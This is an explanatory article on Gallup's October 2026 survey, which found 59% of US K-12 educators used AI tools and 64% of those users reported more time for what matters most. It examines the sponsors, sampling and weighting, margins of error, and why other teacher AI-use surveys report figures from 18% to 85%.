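# Gallup's October 2026 finding that 59% of US K-12 educators used AI tools

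## What did Gallup find, and what was the survey about?

On 14 October 2026, the American polling company Gallup published *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, in which Megan Brenan (2026) reported that 59% of K-12 educators (kindergarten to the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18) in the United States had used artificial intelligence (AI) tools during the 2025-26 school year. Of those users, 64% said the tools freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Gallup carried out the survey with the Walton Family Foundation and The Mattering Institute. AI was only one topic in the survey, which was mainly about whether people who work in schools feel that they matter there.

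Jeff Utecht, a consultant who writes and speaks about AI in education, gives details of the survey in his blog post *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (2026). He reports that Gallup surveyed 1,952 educators in July and August 2026, and that "AI tools" included chatbots and adaptive learning systems. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language; a teacher might ask one for a quiz or a letter to parents. An adaptive learning system is software that gives pupils exercises and chooses each new one based on how they did on the last. The category is wide enough that a teacher who has never used a chatbot could fairly answer yes if their class spends an hour a week on an adaptive mathematics program.

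The threshold for counting as a user is also low, so the 59% includes educators who tried a chatbot once in the autumn of 2025 and then stopped, as well as those who plan every lesson with one.

In October, Gallup wrote of "K-12 educators", which in ordinary American usage can include principals, counsellors and classroom aides, as well as people in private schools. For an earlier survey in the same series, in February and March 2026, it interviewed 2,069 teachers, all in public schools. Gallup uses the terms inconsistently, with "teachers" in Brenan's title and "educators" in the summary line beneath it. The difference may be small in practice, since teachers are by far the largest professional group in any school, but "educator" is the safer word for the October results.

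### The three organisations

Gallup became known for its opinion polls, which George Gallup began publishing in 1935. It also has a large consulting business and describes its work as delivering "analytics and advice" to leaders and organisations. It regularly conducts surveys like this one for outside partners.

The Walton Family Foundation is a grant-making charity run by descendants of Sam and Helen Walton, whose family fortune comes from Walmart, the retail chain Sam Walton founded. It works in school education, the protection of rivers and oceans, and the family's home region in and around Arkansas. In May 2026 it announced more than $220 million in active grants for reading and mathematics from kindergarten to 8th grade, according to its *Teachers* page. The same page carries an August 2025 item headed "How AI Helps Teachers Build Capacity and Reinvest in Students", so the foundation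 had taken a favourable view of teachers using AI more than a year before the October survey came out.

The Mattering Institute is much smaller, with what it calls a "small, dedicated team" led by Jennifer Wallace, a journalist and author. It offers organisations training for their leaders, along with "mattering audits" and other tools for making staff feel valued. Its clients include companies, universities, hospitals, and police and fire services. The institute therefore has an obvious interest in a finding that most educators do not feel they matter a great deal.

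Sponsors with interests of this kind are more likely to influence which questions are asked and which answers reach a headline than the accuracy of the numbers. Gallup did the polling, and neither partner gains much from a miscounted percentage. Gallup led with the finding that 64% of users gained time, though it would have been equally accurate to report that more than a third gained none.

The October survey is part of *Teaching for Tomorrow*, a series about teachers' working lives that Gallup and the foundation publish. One earlier report, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), was mainly about AI and found that six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for their work. A later survey, in September 2025, covered classroom materials and found that a quarter of teachers were short of key resources. The survey of early 2026 covered what schools expect of their staff. Gallup's *Unclear and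 Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) reported that fewer than half of public school teachers thought the standard expectations for excellent teaching were fully realistic. That survey also included questions about guidance on AI. By October, AI was a recurring topic in surveys that were mainly about other subjects.

### Who used AI, and who gained time

AI use varied with age but was not highest among the youngest educators. Utecht reports the highest rate, 67%, among educators aged 40 to 49 and the lowest, 46%, among those aged 60 and over, with all other age groups in between. The 2025 survey had found heavier use among early-career teachers, at 69%. Both results can be true, because some people start teaching later in life and because the surveys did not ask the same question of the same population. Still, the October figures give little support to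 the idea that AI use in schools is mainly a habit of young educators and will spread as older staff retire.

Gallup then asked the users what the tools had done to the time they had for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Utecht reports four groups of answers:

- 13% had a lot more time
- 51% had somewhat more time
- 29% noticed no effect
- 7% said AI had cost them time

Brenan's 64% is the sum of the top two answers. Four in five of those respondents chose the milder one, "somewhat more time", so the typical user in this group reported a modest gain. The answers don't specify hours, so it is impossible to tell how large that gain was. One teacher may describe twenty minutes a week as "somewhat more", while another who saves the same amount may report no gain.

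Still, nine users gained time for every one who lost it. If AI tools had made no systematic difference, and good and bad experiences had occurred at random, the two groups should have been roughly equal in size. Careless answering alone can't easily explain a nine-to-one ratio, though people who choose a tool may also be inclined to think well of it.

Gallup asked about time for particular parts of the job, which is narrower than time saved overall. An educator's answer therefore depends both on how long a task takes with AI and on what they do with the time left over. A teacher who used to spend Sunday evening writing worksheets, but now finishes them in half the time with a chatbot and spends the rest of the evening with family, could truthfully answer "no effect", since none of the saved time went back into the job. A colleague whose principal filled the spare hour with a new reporting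 duty could give the same answer. The 29% probably includes some people in both positions, along with others for whom the tools were no faster.

A teacher might also save no time overall but move an hour from formatting documents to talking with pupils, and count that as a gain. So the 64% figure does not estimate how many users work shorter weeks.

### The result for all educators

The percentages about time describe only educators who used AI. Multiplying them by 59%, the share who used it, gives the percentages for all educators. For example, 64% of users gained time, which is about 38% of all educators (0.59 × 0.64 = 0.378).

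| Experience in the 2025-26 school year | Share of AI users | Share of all educators |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI, a lot more time for what matters most | 13% | 8% |
| Used AI, somewhat more time | 51% | 30% |
| Used AI, no effect | 29% | 17% |
| Used AI, lost time | 7% | 4% |
| Did not use AI | – | 41% |

The 38% could be slightly off because the published inputs are rounded to whole numbers. Unrounded figures between 58.5% and 59.5% and between 63.5% and 64.5% would produce a result between about 37% and 38%.

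A headline such as "64% of teachers say AI gives them more time" would therefore overstate the finding. It would wrongly count about 26 in every 100 educators as having gained time, when they had either not used AI or had used it without gaining any. Less seriously, it would also replace "educators" with "teachers". Brenan writes in the summary that 59% used the tools "and 64% of them" gained time, but people can easily drop "of them" when they repeat the number in a speech or on a slide.

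Sixty-two percent of educators did not report saving time with AI, but about two thirds of them had not used it, so the figure does not measure how often AI failed to help. Among all educators, 21% had used AI without saving time, with 17% noticing no effect and 4% losing time.

Using the 64% figure to predict what would happen if the remaining 41% of educators took up AI tools requires assuming that they resemble current users. They may not, because teachers who expect AI to help with their particular work are more likely to try it. A kindergarten teacher who spends most of the day leading songs, tying shoelaces and settling playground disputes, for example, may have good reason not to use chatbots. But other non-users may have stayed away because their district forbids the tools or nobody has shown them how to use them, and they could gain as much as anyone. The October figures don't distinguish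 educators who chose not to use AI from those who lacked permission or training.

The 64% covers only educators who used AI, so the share of all educators who gained time also depends on the rate of use, which varied by age. As an illustration, if users of every age gained time at the same rate, about 43% of all educators in their forties would have gained time, compared with 29% of those aged 60 and over. More than half of the older group had not used AI, so findings about users describe only a minority of that group.

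### The Mattering Gap

The AI questions come from a larger report, *The Mattering Gap Among K-12 Educators*. According to Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Educator Research* page, the report's purpose was to learn how everyday interactions with students, colleagues and school leaders affect whether educators feel seen, appreciated and able to contribute. It also covered burnout and whether educators see a future for themselves in schools.

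The sociologist Morris Rosenberg and his colleague Claire McCullough introduced the social psychology term "mattering" in 1981, in work on adolescents. It means a person's sense that other people notice them, care what becomes of them and rely on them. It differs from self-esteem, which is a judgement about oneself. A teacher can be sure of being good at the job and still suspect that nobody at the school would notice if someone else did it. The psychologist Isaac Prilleltensky later described mattering as having two sides, feeling valued and adding value, and Wallace's popular definition includes both. On a podcast from the National Association of Independent Schools, NAIS (2026), Wallace called mattering a fundamental human need to feel valued and to have a chance to add value to the world.

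Gallup found that 35% of educators feel they matter a great deal at their school. The other 65% would include educators who feel fairly well appreciated on most days, so that figure is not the share who feel worthless there.

By Utecht's account of the survey, 85% of respondents said that helping a student through something difficult makes them feel they matter a great deal, while only 9% said the same about completing administrative or required paperwork.

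Although 85% of these educators do something that makes them feel they matter, only 35% feel that they matter at their school. Prilleltensky's two sides of mattering, adding value and feeling valued, offer a likely explanation. A teacher who sits with a frightened fourteen-year-old after class knows at once that the hour helped, but whether the school values the teacher depends on the principal and colleagues, who may never hear about it. Such moments may also be rare, so an educator can rate them very highly and still spend most of the week on other things.

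Educators who feel they matter little or not at all fare worse. In this group, 68% report frequent burnout and fewer than half expect to stay in education for the long term, according to the Walton Family Foundation. Like the 64%, these figures describe a subgroup and do not apply to everyone outside the 35%, so it would be wrong to write that "two thirds of educators feel undervalued and most of those are burned out."

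A single survey also cannot show whether feeling unimportant or exhaustion came first. Feeling unimportant may wear people down, but a person who is already exhausted tends to see indifference everywhere, and a badly run school will produce both complaints. In May 2026 the foundation reported frequent burnout among 77% of teachers who face unrealistic expectations, which points to another possible cause. That figure comes from a different survey of a different group, so comparing the two percentages does not show which problem is worse. They do suggest that heavy workloads and low mattering overlap, and that some of the apparent effect of one is due to the other. The Mattering Institute's pitch to employers calls mattering "a key driver of performance", but an association between two sets of answers cannot support a claim that strong.

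Among educators who incorporate what Gallup calls "creative production" daily or weekly, 42% feel they matter a great deal, compared with 22% of those who never do. Making things may well give people a sense of purpose. But principals who respect their staff probably also let them try projects like a film or a school newspaper, so that respect could explain both the projects and the feeling of mattering.

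AI was a minor part of the survey. Gallup lists recognition and support, growth opportunities and creative practice as things that might help educators feel that they matter. The foundation's summary of the report, published the same day as Brenan's article, covers mattering, burnout and plans to leave, and doesn't mention AI. Neither the summary nor the article connects the use of AI tools with how valued educators feel. Brenan took two questions from a survey on another subject and wrote a separate article about them.

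### "The parts of the job that matter most"

That origin helps clarify the vaguest phrase in the finding. Gallup asked users about the parts of the job that matter most *to them*, so each respondent decided what those were. Utecht's summary includes the example "such as working with students", but the answers about mattering suggest that most educators would have thought of something similar without it. It is plausible that educators care about a task that gives 85% of them a strong sense of mattering and would like to hand over one that does so for only 9%.

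The most natural reading of the 64% is that users finished routine work faster and had more time for their pupils. Several people who passed on the news took it that way. Utecht summarizes the result as "More time for kids", and two days after Gallup's article, K-12 Dive, a trade publication for school administrators, covered it as a story about time to interact with students.

The reading is plausible, but it goes beyond what the educators answered. Gallup's questions about mattering concerned what makes educators feel significant, while the question about AI concerned what is important to them, and the two can differ. A special education teacher may find a pupil's support plan tedious to write and unrewarding to finish, yet consider it one of their most important tasks because the pupil's legal right to help depends on it. Another teacher may care most about designing lessons. If a chatbot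 saves that teacher an hour on attendance letters, and the teacher spends it improving a unit on the Civil War, the teacher would truthfully answer "more time", even though no student got more of the teacher's attention.

The 85% and the 9% also come from all educators, whether or not they use AI. Those who use it may differ from the rest in what they value, for instance because educators with the most paperwork had the most reason to try it. The published figures include no breakdown that would test this. Among users, 64% reported "more time for what matters most to me." For many of them that very likely meant students, but Gallup did not count how many.

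## How far can the 59% and the 64% be trusted?

Both percentages come from one sample. According to Utecht, Gallup surveyed the 1,952 educators through the Gallup Panel between 28 July and 14 August 2026. The panel is a group of roughly 100,000 American adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. It is probability-based, meaning that Gallup chooses at random whom to invite. Many online panels are opt-in, meaning that anyone can sign up, and Gallup warns that they may contain "professional respondents" who take many surveys in a short time for the rewards. Educators who often take online surveys for rewards are probably also quicker than most to try a chatbot, so an opt-in panel could overstate AI use.

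### How Gallup builds a sample

Gallup began recruiting the panel in 2004. It calls random telephone numbers and writes to random home addresses. Gallup (2022) puts the typical recruitment rate at about 10%.

New members give their age, gender, education, race, ethnicity and postcode, and Gallup also asks about their occupation. Gallup uses these profiles to find people who would be hard to reach by dialling at random. As early as March 2018, it used the panel to poll teachers about the effects of digital devices on students.

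Gallup usually draws a stratified sample from the members who fit. It sorts them into groups, for instance by age, and picks people at random within each group, sending more invitations to groups that tend not to reply. According to Gallup's information page for members, they can expect two or three surveys a month, and the reward averages around $5. About 40% of the people invited usually complete a 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. The educator survey stayed open for 18 days, which may have raised the rate.

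Gallup then weights the answers. Each respondent starts with a base weight that corrects for unequal chances of selection, so a person who had half the usual chance counts double. For most surveys, Gallup next adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on age, gender, education, ethnicity and region, a process statisticians call raking. Suppose men make up 20% of a sample but 25% of the population. Gallup would multiply each man's weight by 1.25 and each woman's by 0.94, then correct for age, which slightly changes the balance of men and women, and repeat until all the characteristics match.

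Raking requires reliable figures for the population. Gallup usually takes these from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, but they describe all adults, and educators are far more likely to be women and to have a degree. For its early 2026 survey of public school teachers, Gallup used official figures on teachers and schools instead. It typically skips raking when it samples a small group whose make-up is unknown, and it might treat a loosely defined group such as "educators" the same way. Without raking, the sample could contain too few people under 30, who tend to leave the panel sooner. That would probably move the 59% only slightly, since the youngest educators were neither the heaviest nor the lightest users of AI.

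People who decline to take part are a bigger worry. If 10% of the people Gallup approaches join the panel, and 40% of members answer a given survey, only about 4% of those it originally selected end up in the results. That does no harm if the people who answer resemble the people who don't. Before weighting, the error is:

error = (1 − response rate) × (AI use among those who answer − AI use among those who don't)

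With a response rate of 4%, a five-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents would produce an error of 0.96 × 5, or 4.8 points. Weighting corrects for the part of that gap due to age, education and similar traits, but not the part due to temperament or workload.

Such a gap could raise or lower the 59%. People comfortable with online forms may be more willing to join a panel and to try AI, which would raise it. But the busiest educators have the least time for surveys and perhaps the most reason to use AI, which would lower it. Many educators are busy even in summer. The Walton Family Foundation cites Gallup research from March 2026 in which 71% of US teachers had at least one second job.

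### Who counted as an educator

Neither Brenan's summary nor Gallup's web page for the full report defines "educator", and Gallup has used the word in more than one sense. The web page introduces the research as a study of "U.S. K-12 teachers", which suggests that "educators" means teachers here. An earlier Gallup report for the foundation also had "Educators" in its title, and its sample included only public school teachers. But Gallup's *K-12 Workers Have Highest Burnout Rate in U.S.*, from 2022, uses "educators" for workers in schools, colleges and universities generally.

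The size of the October sample is weak evidence that Gallup surveyed a wider group than teachers. About four million people teach in American schools, or roughly 1.5% of adults. A panel of 100,000 that mirrored the population would contain about 1,500 of them, and if 40% replied, Gallup would have had 600 interviews, but it had 1,952. Including principals, counsellors and classroom aides would help explain the difference, but the panel may also contain more than its share of teachers, because graduates tend to be more willing to take surveys. Gallup occasionally adds people from outside the random panel to samples of small groups, but it says it always discloses this, and Utecht mentions only the panel.

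The definition could shift the 59% by a few points. For example, if 85% of the sample were teachers, 62% of whom used AI, and only 42% of the other staff did, the overall rate would be 59% (0.85 × 62 + 0.15 × 42), three points below the rate for teachers. If the other staff were mostly principals, who write many letters and reports, the published figure might instead be higher than the rate for teachers.

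It is also unclear whether Gallup included private schools, but this matters less. Private schools employ only about a tenth of American teachers, so even if AI use there were ten points higher or lower than in public schools, including them would change the total by about one point.

### The margin of sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample of educators would differ a little from the whole group by chance. Pollsters usually express this as a margin of error at 95% confidence. If they repeated the survey many times and drew a range of that width around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. The formula is:

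margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(design effect)

p is the percentage written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The design effect measures how much precision the survey loses through weighting and the way the panel works, and equals 1 for a simple random sample.

On that simplest assumption, the margin for the 59% is 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/1,952), or ±2.2 points. The 64% describes only the users, about 1,150 people, so its margin is wider, at 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/1,150), or ±2.8 points.

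Weighting widens both margins of error because it makes some people's answers count more than others'. If half the respondents had a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3, the average of the squared weights would be 5 and the square of the average weight would be 4. Dividing 5 by 4 gives a design effect from weighting of 1.25, which means the survey would be only as precise as a simple random sample four-fifths its size.

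Brenan's summary gives no margin for the educator survey, but we can estimate one from another Gallup survey. Between 3 and 17 August 2026, Gallup asked 2,143 adults on the same panel how well schools prepare children for the future. Alabama Daily News' *Americans’ satisfaction with schools is at a low point*, an Associated Press story, gives that survey's margin as ±3.0 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of ±2.12 points at p = 0.5, where the margin is widest. Dividing 3.0 by 2.12 and squaring gives a design effect of 2.0. If the educator survey had the same design effect, its margins would be ±3.1 points for the 59% and ±3.9 for the 64%.

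Other Gallup surveys imply similar design effects. In November 2023 Gallup surveyed 2,271 people aged 12 to 26 and published a margin of ±3.1 points. For the 2022 burnout study, The Hill's *K-12 workers most likely to say they're burned out* reported ±4 points alongside the full sample of 12,319 employees. That margin almost certainly doesn't apply to the full sample, because it would imply a design effect of about 20. For the study's 1,263 K-12 workers, it implies about 2.1. The lowest design effect comes from the early 2026 survey of public school teachers, a more uniform group that Gallup could match to official figures.

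| Survey behind the estimate | Sample | Published margin | Implied design effect | Margin for the 59% | Margin for the 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | – | – | 1.0 | ±2.2 | ±2.8 |
| Public school teachers, early 2026 | 2,069 | ±2.5 | 1.3 | ±2.5 | ±3.2 |
| Adults, August 2026 | 2,143 | ±3.0 | 2.0 | ±3.1 | ±3.9 |
| K-12 workers, February 2022 | 1,263 | ±4 | 2.1 | ±3.2 | ±4.0 |
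| Ages 12 to 26, November 2023 | 2,271 | ±3.1 | 2.3 | ±3.3 | ±4.2 |

With a design effect of 2, the true rate of AI use probably lies between 56% and 62%, and the share of users who would report a gain between 60% and 68%. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain either majority. The 7% figure for users who lost time has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the ratio of gainers to losers, nine to one in the sample, could be as low as about seven to one or as high as fourteen to one.

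Results by age are much less precise. If, say, 500 respondents were in their forties and 250 were 60 or over, the 21-point difference in AI use between the two groups would have a margin of error of about ±10 points. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but a five-point gap between neighbouring age groups could easily be.

### Errors that the margin leaves out

The formula accounts only for chance in who was selected. It leaves out errors that arise if people misremembered, understood the question differently from one another or misjudged their own time.

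Educators had to remember a school year that began up to twelve months before Gallup asked about it. Someone who tried a chatbot once in October may have forgotten, and someone whose marking software has AI built in may never have noticed. Both mistakes would lower the 59%. Others may have counted AI use in July, after the school year had ended, which would raise it. Forgotten and unnoticed use is probably more common, so the 59% may slightly understate how many educators used AI at all.

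The 59% is much too high as a measure of regular use. Malek Ash reported in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* that 32% of teachers used AI at least weekly in 2024-25 and another 28% used it less often. If that split still held in 2025-26, about 53% of users were weekly users. Even if all of them gained time, almost a quarter of the less frequent users would also need to have gained it for the total to reach 64%. So some of the people who reported "more time" had probably used AI no more than a few times a month.

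The 64% also depends on users comparing their year with the one they would have had without AI, which is hard to do accurately. A second-year teacher may credit a chatbot for time she saved by reusing last year's lessons. A teacher whose class grew from 24 pupils to 30 may have saved an hour a week with AI but answered "no effect" because she still felt busier.

Errors like these don't necessarily cancel out. Users are inclined to think well of a tool they chose, and they may remember making a worksheet in five minutes more clearly than the time they spent correcting it. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) quotes Joann Purcell, a mathematics teacher near Chicago, who called looking for the mistakes in AI-written questions "a pain in the butt". These errors most likely push the 64% up, though by how much is unknown.

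A comparison group would have helped. Gallup could have asked every educator, including those who never used AI, whether they had more or less time for what matters most than in the previous year. If 30% of the non-users had also answered "more", something other than AI would have caused a good part of the gain among users.

Asking about hours would have produced a different figure again. In a British poll from August 2026, half of teachers said that AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said that it had reduced their hours (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* that the workload question is about how a week felt, while the hours question is about what happened in it. Gallup's question falls somewhere between the two.

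The 64% can be accurate for current users despite self-selection, but it leaves a wide range of possible results if every educator used AI. If current users' experience stayed the same, the share of all educators who gained time would be between 38%, the present share, if no new users gained any, and 79% if all of them did. The range can't be narrowed using the survey alone, though the true figure is probably below 64% because the keenest educators are likely to have started first.

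The answer choices may have inflated the positive result. The results that Utecht reports have two grades of gain ("a lot more time" and "somewhat more time") but only one category for a loss. Respondents often take the middle of a list as the normal answer, and in a list of four with two gains at the top, "somewhat more time" would look ordinary. But the 7% reported for a loss may be the sum of two answers, such as "somewhat less" and "a lot less", in which case the scale was balanced. Gallup does use balanced scales, as in its August 2026 question on school quality, which offered two grades of satisfaction and two of dissatisfaction.

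The share of users who gained time would drop below half only if more than a quarter of those who chose "somewhat more time" belonged under "no effect". That is possible for such a mild answer, but it would be a large effect for the wording and layout of a question to have.

### The sponsor's interest

The Walton Family Foundation actively promotes AI for teachers. It runs a campaign page, *Six Weeks*, on how AI can give teachers time back. When it announced the 2025 survey, the Walton Family Foundation (2025) called the time savings an "AI dividend" and wrote that "despite the benefits" only 32% of teachers used AI weekly. That phrasing implies that teachers who don't use AI are missing out. Many teachers' union members distrust the foundation because it has been one of the largest private funders of charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside much of the ordinary district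 system.

Big Education Ape (2026) makes the objection harshly in *NOTHING SAYS 'WE CARE ABOUT TEACHERS' LIKE A GALLUP POLL*. The blog compares a Walton-Gallup poll with a survey by the California Teachers Association, a union, and argues that billionaires and unions tell very different stories about the same classrooms. That is a fair reason to read both surveys with care, since a union has interests too, but it doesn't show that either survey's numbers are wrong.

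Asking educators whether AI gave them more time for what matters most invites a more favorable answer than asking whether it added to their work. A survey that asks about time but not about mistakes will also find benefits more easily than drawbacks. Gallup tells its panel members that it is committed to "reporting unbiased opinions" and doesn't work with advocacy groups. But a foundation that campaigns for teachers to use AI is arguably close to being one, and outsiders can't easily check a promise like this.

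Published methods and question wording are a better defence, because they let readers look for bias themselves. For its August 2026 poll on satisfaction with schools, Gallup (2026) printed the exact question and the share who gave each answer, along with results from earlier years. For the survey of public school teachers, it disclosed the margin of error, including the design effect, and the official figures used for weighting. Brenan's summary only paraphrases the question about time, so readers can't check whether it was leading. Gallup's openness elsewhere is a reason to trust its sampling, but it doesn't show that this question was neutral.

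Some of the published results would not help promote AI. More than a third of users saved no time, and the foundation itself said in its May 2026 announcement that most teachers receive little guidance on AI.

Press coverage adds little reassurance because the outlets are all repeating one survey. Some also receive Walton funding. The Associated Press discloses that it receives Walton money for its reporting on water and climate, and Education Week disclosed Walton support for its own coverage in *Many Students Are Disengaged From Learning. What Can Schools Do?* (Langreo, 2026), which reported on another Walton-Gallup survey. Neither disclosure suggests that the foundation influenced a story.

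Polls for other clients are more useful. Ipsos surveyed teachers for NPR in 2026, and Michigan Public reports that a majority of those who used AI for work said it saved them time, though most put the saving at two hours a week or less. The British poll also found more relief than extra work, although its publisher, the education technology trade show Bett, has an obvious interest of its own. The Walton Family Foundation's involvement therefore probably did not produce the gain in Gallup's results, though it may well have made a modest gain look more important.

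## Is use still growing, and why do other surveys give different figures?

AI use among American teachers appears to have leveled off in Gallup's surveys. In March and April 2025, 60% of 2,232 public school teachers told Gallup they had used an AI tool for their work during the 2024-25 school year, compared with 59% for 2025-26. But other pollsters have published figures for American teachers ranging from 18% to 85% since 2023, and in one repeated survey the share nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

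### Gallup's 60% and 59%

The 60% is an average across groups with quite different rates of use. Gallup found that 55% of elementary school teachers had used AI, compared with 67% in middle schools and 66% in high schools. English teachers used it most, at 71%, compared with 59% of mathematics teachers and 52% of elementary teachers who cover most subjects. Use fell with experience, from 69% of teachers in their first five years to 55% of those with more than twenty. It was higher in suburban schools (65%) than in cities (58%) or in towns and rural areas (57%).

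The mix of teachers in a sample therefore affects the total. Replacing ten elementary teachers in every hundred respondents with secondary teachers would raise the overall figure by about one point. Gallup weighted its 2025 sample to match official figures on school level, experience and several other traits, so this should have little effect on the 60% figure.

Sampling error could hide a small change between the two years. For simple random samples of these sizes, the margins of error are 2.0 and 2.2 points. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or ±3.0 points. With a design effect of 2 for the October survey, it would be nearer ±4. A measured fall of one point would then be consistent with anything from a real fall of five points to a real rise of three.

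That calculation wrongly assumes that Gallup asked the same kind of people the same question in both years. In 2025 it used the American Teacher Panel, a standing random sample of public school teachers run by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. In 2026 it used its own panel and reported on "educators", a loosely defined group, which could shift the result by a few points in either direction. How much the change of panel affected the result is unknown.

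The two surveys also covered different periods. The 2025 survey closed on 11 April, when most schools still had about two months to go, so a teacher who first tried a chatbot that May counted as a non-user. The 2026 survey began after the school year had ended. The extra months raise the 2026 figure, perhaps by a point or two, which makes the lack of growth slightly more striking.

The question wording may also have changed. In 2025 Gallup asked about AI tools "for your work or teaching" and gave examples such as preparing lessons and grading. Brenan, summarizing the October results, writes only that educators "used AI tools". If the 2026 question wasn't limited to work or teaching, someone who used a chatbot only to plan a holiday could have said yes, which would raise the 2026 figure.

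Gallup's survey of public school teachers in early 2026 would have made a better comparison, because it used a panel that fits the description of RAND's. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Malek Ash and Senseman's report on the results, says that six in ten teachers use AI, but it attributes that number to "prior research", and the number is the 2025 figure. Listing 60% for 2025, 60% for spring 2026 and 59% for summer 2026 therefore counts one survey twice and makes the plateau look better supported than it is.

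So Gallup's two surveys make another large rise in the share of users unlikely, but they are consistent with modest growth or a small fall. A real rise of five points might not show up if sampling error offset three points and a wider definition of "educator" offset the other two.

### What other pollsters found

The research centre of the newspaper Education Week regularly surveys teachers. Langreo (2026), in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*, reported that 34% of teachers used AI tools in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. These figures include everyone who answered "a little", "some" or "a lot".

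RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* gave a lower starting figure, with 18% of teachers using AI for teaching in the autumn of 2023. In a follow-up for the 2023-24 school year, RAND found that about a quarter used AI to plan lessons or teach. In 2025 it reported that use among students and teachers had risen by at least 15 percentage points in one to two years, which would put teachers at 40% or higher.

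In 2023, RAND's figure was about half of Education Week's. A teacher who had tried a chatbot twice could easily answer "a little" to Education Week's question, while RAND's phrase "using AI for teaching" suggests more regular use. In the follow-up, RAND mentioned a 2023 poll by another firm that suggested higher use, but added that measurement problems made it hard to know for sure.

The highest figure comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and civil rights. Its report on AI in schools, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), found that 85% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used AI in class in 2024-25. Like companies that sell AI, the center can benefit from a high figure. The report links heavy use of AI in schools to data breaches, deepfakes and other harms, and those warnings are more urgent if AI use is common.

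Two American polls from 2026 differ by a similar amount. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found that 62% of 545 teachers had used AI for their work. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a poll for the technology company IBM, found that 84% of 1,019 educators had used AI tools. Illingworth reports that a YouGov poll published in August 2026 found that around 80% of teachers in Britain use AI regularly.

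| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Autumn 2023 | K-12 teachers | Using AI for teaching | 18% |
| RAND | 2023-24 school year | K-12 teachers | Using AI to plan lessons or teach | About 25% |
| Education Week, in Langreo | 2023, 2024 and 2025 | K-12 teachers | Using AI "a little", "some" or "a lot" | 34%, 32% and 61% |
| Gallup | March-April 2025 | 2,232 public school teachers | Any AI tool for work or teaching that school year | 60% |
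| Laird and colleagues | June-August 2025 | 806 teachers, grades 6-12 | At least one use from a list, in class, that school year | 85% |
| Ipsos | April-May 2026 | 545 teachers, a few in preschools | Ever using AI for any task as a teacher | 62% |
| Morning Consult | July 2026 | 1,019 K-12 educators | Having used AI tools | 84% |
| Gallup, in Brenan | July-August 2026 | 1,952 K-12 educators | AI tools during the 2025-26 school year | 59% |
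| YouGov, in Illingworth | Published August 2026 | 1,033 UK teachers | Using AI regularly | About 80% |

Later surveys don't consistently show higher use. The highest American figure is from 2025, and two surveys from the summer of 2026 differ by 25 percentage points.

### Two answers for the same school year

Gallup's 60% and the Center's 85% both describe 2024-25, so growth in use can't explain the gap. Both surveys also defined AI broadly. Gallup asked whether teachers had used "any AI tools, like chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms". The Center counted adaptive tests as well.

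Part of the gap exists because the Center left out kindergarten through fifth grade, where teachers use AI least. Gallup's figure for middle and high schools is about 66%, so comparing the same grades narrows the 25-point gap by roughly six points.

The question format probably explains much of the remaining difference. Gallup asked one yes-or-no question, so teachers had to recall for themselves what might count. The Center showed teachers a list of ways AI can be used in class, asked them to mark "if each was used in your class" during the last school year, and counted everyone who marked at least one. A list reminds people of things they had forgotten or had never thought of as AI. For example, a science teacher whose district bought an adaptive test might say no to Gallup because she associates "AI" with ChatGPT, but yes to the Center when she reads "adaptive testing".

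The Center's wording also covers AI use in class by people other than the teacher. A teacher whose pupils practised on an AI program the school had chosen could select the item without ever having opened a chatbot.

The Center's detailed results show how much its list of uses raises the overall figure. The most common use, developing curriculum and content, reached 69%, close to Gallup's 66% for the same grades. The other 16 points of the Center's 85% come from teachers who marked only other uses on the list. Laird and colleagues found that 40% of teachers reported three to six uses and 29% reported seven to ten, so counting only teachers with at least three uses would also have given a headline figure of 69%.

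The surveys' results also differ on single tasks, so the length of the list can't be the whole explanation. In the Center's survey, 45% of teachers reported using AI grading tools, while in Gallup's, 25% had ever used AI to grade work or give feedback. Some teachers in the Center's survey may have been thinking of software that marks multiple-choice tests, which existed long before chatbots. Gallup's figure also includes elementary teachers, who may have less written work to grade.

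The samples may also differ in their enthusiasm for technology. RAND recruits its panel at random. The Center surveyed teachers online and used quotas, setting in advance how many respondents of each kind it needed. Quotas can give a sample the right number of men, women and Southerners, but they don't ensure that its members have typical attitudes to technology. Neither organisation has published a comparison that would separate the effect of sampling from that of question wording.

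Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. Gallup's 60% is the better estimate of the share of teachers who knowingly used AI for their work. The Center's 85% is more useful to a parent who wants to know how likely it is that a child's lessons involved some kind of AI.

### One sample, four figures

The NPR/Ipsos poll gives a cleaner view of what wording does, because the same 545 teachers answered several questions about use in the same week. Ipsos got these results:

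- 62% had used AI for some task as a teacher
- 54% used it at least one day a week for lesson planning, other preparation or administration
- 41% said their students used it in the classroom at least one day a week
- 23% used it themselves during lessons at least one day a week

A headline could present any of these figures as the share of teachers with AI in their work. The first and last differ by 39 points, more than Gallup's figure differs from the Center's, and none of that difference comes from sampling or the passage of time. Similarly, *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports that 54% of British teachers use AI to plan lessons but only 11% use it during live teaching.

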